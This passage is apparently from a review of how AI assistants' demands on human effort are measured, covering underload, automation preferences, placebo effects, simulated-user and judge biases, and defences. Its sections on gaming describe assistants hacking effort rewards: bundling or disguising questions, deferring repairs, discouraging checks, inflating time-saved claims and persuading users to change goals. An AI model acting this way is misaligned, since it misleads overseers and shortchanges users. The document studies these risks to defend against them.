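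### When there is too little to do

Effort terms usually treat less effort as better, all the way down to zero. But Babaei and colleagues describe a view of mental workload in which poor performance can come from too little load (*underload*) as well as too much. Underload matters most when a person has to monitor an assistant that rarely requires intervention, because their attention can drift. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what the assistant has been doing.

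A developer who once approved every change to a program may now receive one summary a day. The developer spends less effort, but also knows less about the code and may be slower to spot a strange result. In the monitoring tasks that Matthews and colleagues reviewed, people who reported more effort performed better, which fits this concern. That correlation doesn't prove that a more demanding job would have kept the others alert, and staying alert when little happens can be tiring.

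Adding needless questions would be a poor remedy. In Anthropic's test, testers missed most of the dangerous commands despite a steady stream of approval requests. Leaving the person a substantial part of the job, such as designing the tests the agent's code must pass, would probably help more.

### Reasons to let the assistant act alone

Some people want full delegation even when it works badly, and they find an assistant that always tries to teach them a nuisance. Six of the 20 participants in Khurana and colleagues' study preferred the automated assistant, and most of the six were men with a computing background. One said he didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and just wanted to get the work done. An older participant had little patience for experimenting.

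How much help people need can also affect how much automation they want. In the feeding study, people with more severe impairments rated automation more favourably, and one wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another participant had spent about 45 minutes steering a robot arm to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth, whereas trials with the feeding robot averaged a minute and a half. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* mentions three daily users of a robot arm who lost independence because it automated too little. They had to switch modes so often that they gave up using it for tasks such as eating and relied on carers instead.

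Other people with similar needs want to keep a larger role. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm mobility chose their preferred level of automation from 0 to 10. The most common choice was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels, because they valued their independence from technical devices. But they agreed that they needed some automation.

More capable models also need to ask users fewer questions. If the assistant in the lock example were right 98% of the time, its question would waste the buyer's time. So a model that acts alone more often because it is right more often isn't over-automating.

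But greater ability doesn't remove every reason to ask. A question can still be worthwhile when a mistake would be very serious. A better model can't infer whether the buyer would enjoy installing the lock without some sign from the buyer. And for someone who wants to learn, a more reliable assistant may make it more tempting to skip the practice.

### Alternatives to minimising effort

Letting people set the level of help avoids having to guess how much control they want. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted a robot arm's assistance for themselves, and all of them settled on a setting. Collier and colleagues point out that people in that study chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the best one.

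Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for α, which they could turn at any time. It started at 0.5, and in 54% of trials the average setting stayed at or near that value. About 20% of trials were close to full automation and 5% were fully manual. Participants didn't touch the dial in two-thirds of the trials, perhaps because adjusting it was extra work. A developer who offers such a setting therefore still chooses for many users by picking the default.

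Another option is to penalize only unwanted effort. Suppose someone expects to spend 45 minutes writing a wedding speech and 15 minutes formatting it, and looks forward to the writing. An ordinary effort term penalizes all 60 minutes, so the assistant scores best by doing everything. If the developer penalizes only the formatting time, taking over the writing no longer improves the assistant's score on that term. But the assistant might still take it over if the objective rewards a more polished speech. To prevent that, the developer would need to give a positive value to the person's own contribution, or let the person reserve the writing for themselves.

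Sun and colleagues took a small step in this direction by rewarding an agent for following simulated users' preferences. Some users wanted no questions, some wanted at least three, and others wanted the agent to try the task before asking. The approach is harder to apply to learning, because students may want the skill but not the exercise that builds it. An assistant that removed whatever felt unpleasant at the time would still give them the answers.

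A more ambitious alternative is to preserve the person's options. In robotics and artificial intelligence, *empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can still bring about. A buyer who can choose any of eight locks has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. This falls to zero if the assistant orders a lock the buyer can't return, because only one outcome remains, but stays at 3 if the assistant puts the lock in the basket and waits.

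An assistant that maximised the buyer's empowerment would avoid irreversible steps without needing to know which lock the buyer prefers. Liu and colleagues call for AI design to move towards "empowerment and care", although their experiments don't test such an objective. The simple formula gives eight nearly identical locks the same score as eight very different ones, and it would protect a person's skills only if the outcomes included what they could do without the assistant. More options also mean more to read and decide, so a developer would still have to weigh them against effort.

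## Can effort measures be gamed?

An assistant can improve its score on an effort measure without saving anyone effort. For example, the number of questions an assistant asks is a rough guide to effort until a developer rewards a low number. The assistant can then score better by asking fewer but longer questions. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control.

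Sometimes gaming is deliberate. A company might stop counting confirmation requests just before it publishes its figures, and a model that worked out how it was scored could deliberately inflate its score. Gaming can also be unintentional. If longer messages happen to score better in training, the model will drift towards writing them. A better measure can correct this drift, but anyone gaming the measure deliberately will look for flaws in the new one too.

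Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model in training finds an unintended way to score well. Yao and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for task success can exploit the user's feedback by asking for it constantly. Their own agents kept returning to the user without gaining any information in between, so they penalised involving the user twice in a row. An agent could game that penalty too, by running a pointless test between two guesses.

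Sun and colleagues' agent shows more clearly how an effort measure can drift. Training greatly improved the agent's effort score with simulated users, but with real programmers the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model.

The evidence for other kinds of gaming varies:

| Way to improve the score | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put several questions in one message | Observed, with a small effect |
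| Move requests into a category that isn't counted | Many requests go uncounted, but there is no clear sign of agents moving them |
| End the session early and leave repairs for later | Possible |
| Make answers look finished so that people check less | Possible, though people do sometimes check less and miss more |
| Overstate how long the person would have taken alone | Observed as an error, not as a strategy |
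| Use pleasant wording to improve ratings | Possible, but related experiments found no clear effect |

### Leaving effort out of the count

An agent limited to one message can still put several questions in it, as the shopping agents showed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this bundling reduced the savings only slightly, because the one-message limit raised the average number of questions per message only from 1.9 to 2.1.

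However, these agents had only been told about the limit. Training a model to send fewer messages would give it much more opportunity to learn to bundle questions. Bundling isn't always gaming, though, because one message with three questions may interrupt a person less than three separate messages.

An agent can also disguise an optional question as a required one, for example by asking which order a customer means as part of a security check. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, limiting the agent to one question reduced optional messages by 2.00 per task, while exempt messages rose from 3.44 to 3.70. If every extra exempt message were a disguised question, disguise would explain 13% of the reduction. The true share is probably smaller, because exempt messages rose almost as much under the value-of-information rule, which didn't reduce optional messages at all.

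The boundary between optional and required requests is still a weak point. A language model decided which requests were optional. When Zhang and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two people on 100 cases, it agreed with them 91% of the time on average, and every disagreement affected whether the request counted towards measured effort. An agent trained to reduce measured effort could learn to write requests that the language model wrongly exempts. Counting every request would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise agents for steps that company policy requires.

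An assistant can shorten a session by leaving the user with more work later. Suppose one assistant takes 12 minutes to book a flight because it asks for the name on the traveller's passport. Another guesses the name and finishes in five, but the traveller spends 40 minutes on the phone three weeks later to correct it. Training assistants to minimise session time would favour the second one, although the traveller spends 33 more minutes overall.

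Answers that look finished can have a similar effect. A person might spend three minutes checking a rough itinerary but 20 seconds on one with neat headings and a confident summary, even if both contain the same wrong date. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered the assistant's questions reviewed its answers faster and accepted more of the planted mistakes. Nobody had trained that assistant to discourage checking, but training with a reward for short review times could have favoured the same behaviour.

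### Inflated estimates of time saved

When a developer measures effort as time saved, the assistant can improve its score by exaggerating how long the person would have taken alone. Suppose a report takes 25 minutes by hand and 20 with an assistant. If the assistant says in its summary that the manual time is 60 minutes, the saving will appear to be 40 minutes instead of five. METR's LLM judge usually overestimated manual times, but this was an estimation error, not an attempt to make the agents look good.

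Users can't easily correct such claims, because many already expect AI to make work easier. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people predicted lower ratings with AI on all five effort questions. When the helper was another participant, they predicted lower ratings on only two, mental demand and how hard they would have to work. People who used the AI gave significantly higher ratings than predicted on three questions, including mental demand.

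An assistant also shouldn't supply the other estimates used to score it. Zhang and colleagues had three GPT models estimate how much each proposed question would reveal about the user's needs. Among the questions the models approved, these estimates did not correlate with the LLM judge's ratings of question value. The models weren't cheating, but a developer still could not have used their estimates to identify good questions.

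### What belief in AI does to ratings

A person's ratings might improve simply because they believe an AI is helping. Researchers test this with a *placebo*, a system that people think is AI but that does nothing.

In the second experiment of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), participants did 40 word-unscrambling puzzles without help and 40 with an AI that supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without. They solved about 61% either way, but afterwards still rated their performance as better with the AI.

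In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that the AI would worsen their performance and increase their stress, but on average these people still expected to do better with it. Across the 58 people whose performance the researchers analysed, responses on a letter-recognition task were slightly faster when the supposed AI was on (604 milliseconds against 611). Workload ratings and skin conductance didn't change detectably.

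In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, a third team (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) gave 28 students the same computer mouse three times. They described it once as an ordinary mouse, once as using AI to predict movements, and once as using AI with a body sensor. Expected performance rose from 3.6 out of 7 to about 5.6 with either AI description. None of the students suspected a trick, and some said the movement felt smoother, but the students' speed and accuracy didn't change significantly.

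The table gives average Raw TLX scores for the experiments that report them. None of the differences is statistically significant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Without supposed AI | With supposed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, separate groups | 255 | 65.4 | 65.9 and 64.3 |
| Word puzzles, same people | 75 | 66.8 | 71.8 |
| Computer mouse, same people | 28 | 39.2 | 37.6 and 35.7 |

Belief in AI therefore raises expectations more reliably than it lowers workload ratings. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that compare work with and without an assistant, but a bias of a few points is still possible. In the second puzzle experiment, the supposed AI raised the average by five points, half the smallest difference that Gong and colleagues treat as meaningful. The experiments were short, and the mouse study was too small to detect a minor effect reliably.

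A friendly tone might affect ratings differently from a claim about AI. In the only related evidence here, Kuo and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that politely restated requests raised rather than lowered people's workload, but it also gave them more text to read. A fairer test would give people equally long answers with the same content, some warm and some neutral. If the warm answers lowered workload ratings without changing time or errors, an assistant could use tone to game the questionnaire.

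### Simulated users and LLM judges

Training with simulated users adds another source of error, because a model can learn to save effort for users who don't behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent.

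The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. As simulated users, most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did, partly because they gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

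Simulated users can distort effort measures by volunteering more information than real people do. A person might write only "I need to return something", so the agent has to ask for a name and an order number. If a simulated user gives both without being asked, the same agent looks less demanding. Zhang and colleagues' reserved simulated customers avoid this problem, but they may withhold more than real customers would.

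Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100 on their similarity to people. The best scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When the researchers rewrote one model's instructions to reflect their findings, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour did no better. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models had trouble playing their roles.

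LLM judges have their own biases. After the conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, though it rated task completion slightly lower than they did. An assistant trained on such ratings could score highly for conversations that people found robotic.

A judge can also favour models from its own company. In 84 comparisons of readability between an OpenAI model and another company's, Zhang and colleagues' OpenAI judge disagreed with annotators eight times, always in favour of the OpenAI model. The annotators usually preferred the OpenAI messages too, so bias explains only a small part of the judge's preference. Replacing the judge wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. Relative to its ratings of other models, Grok-4.6 rated questions from its own company's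 models 3.4 points out of 100 higher than the OpenAI judge did.

Kuo and colleagues suggest that their workload forecasts might one day provide feedback for training models. But the forecasting model missed the hidden item names that made one mock shop tiring to use. Training a design assistant on those forecasts would do little to discourage it from hiding names, and its score could improve while its shops became harder to use.

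### Changing what the person wants

An assistant might also lower effort by getting the person to want something easier. Suppose someone wants to plan a walking holiday with four stops, and the assistant persuades them to book a resort instead. Planning takes 10 minutes rather than 90, and the person says they are happy with the result. The measures of effort and satisfaction improve, although the person has given up the holiday they asked for.

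The simple objective *R* − *w* · *U* can reward this, depending on which goal the developer uses to score success. Suppose the weighted effort is 0.5 for the walking holiday and 0.1 for the resort:

| Plan | Goal used for scoring | Success | Weighted effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking holiday | Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Resort | New | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Resort | Original | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

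Scoring an assistant against the user's new goal rewards it for persuading the user to change goals, and scoring it against the original goal removes that incentive. But people often have good reasons to change their minds. If a user is planning a hiking trip and the assistant discovers that the trails are closed, scoring it against the original goal would penalise useful advice.

Evidence for this kind of gaming is indirect. In two of Liu and colleagues' three experiments, people gave up on more problems after losing access to AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people who had just used AI were more likely to choose it again. So using an assistant can change what people attempt, but nobody had trained these assistants to have that effect.

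Tests with simulated users can easily miss an agent that changes what people want. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, each shopper's goal is fixed, and the score compares the purchase with that goal. The agent therefore has no reason to change what the shopper wants, and the test can't detect whether it would do so with a real person. Researchers could check by having people write down their goals before using the assistant and asking them weeks later whether they still endorse any change. A comparison group that received the same facts without the assistant's recommendations would help separate persuasion from learning.

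### Defences and their gaps

Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. When Grok-4.6 handled telecom tasks with a limit of one question, Zhang and colleagues' review step reduced messages by 17.4% but attention cost by only 8.1%. A developer who looked only at messages would have reported more than twice the saving. However, neither measure would include repairs made after the session ends. Combining all the measures into one reward also creates a new target, so it is better to keep some out of training.

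The developer could find postponed repairs through a *delayed follow-up*, either by contacting a random sample of users a month later or by checking company records for refunds and corrections. This would catch the phone call about the misspelled passport name, but not a mistake that nobody noticed or that a colleague quietly fixed. Annoyed users may also be less likely to reply.

Comparing assistants at equal task quality shows whether one saves effort only by doing worse work. Suppose assistant A scores 80 with ten minutes of human effort, or 60 with two minutes when it isn't allowed to ask questions. Using each version for half the tasks averages a score of 70 with six minutes of effort. If assistant B also scores 70 with six minutes, it saves no more effort than a mixture of A's two versions.

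Zhang and colleagues used this kind of mixture to match agents on how much attention they required, then compared their scores. Agents with the review step scored 0.2 points higher than agents without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The review step's earlier saving in attention therefore mostly reflects asking less, not getting a better result from the same attention.

This defence depends on a good measure of quality. In Zhou and colleagues' study, of the conversations that failed the automatic check, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may have rejected valid solutions, and some people may have missed errors. Either way, two assistants with equal automatic scores may not be equally useful.

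Low *recall* of the user's unstated requirements can reveal that an assistant is saving effort by not asking about them. In the shopping tasks, the assistant asked no questions in 27% of sessions with the original review step, compared with 11% under the limits alone, and recall fell. But researchers can rarely calculate recall outside prepared tasks. An assistant could also raise recall by asking users to list every preference they have. That would count as only one question, so researchers would also need to measure the length of the user's reply.

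*Seeded errors* are mistakes planted in an assistant's answers to test whether people check faster because the answers are better or because they are checking less carefully. If people review the answers twice as fast and still catch as many planted mistakes, the time saving is more likely to be real. The test gives little evidence about whether people catch other kinds of mistakes, and people who know about it may check more carefully than usual. It also needs safeguards, since a planted mistake in real work can cause harm if nobody catches it.

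The final defence is to keep data from some real people out of training. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated user and another to evaluate it. They also suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Their participants were paid to play roles, so even this check may miss how people behave when they have actually lost an order.

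Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an assistant, each on a different group of people, and the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 3.7 points better than the average by luck alone. If the developer releases that version and repeats the process every month, the test participants' answers influence the assistant even though it never trains on them. Testing the chosen version again on new people would remove the effect of luck in the selection from the published result.
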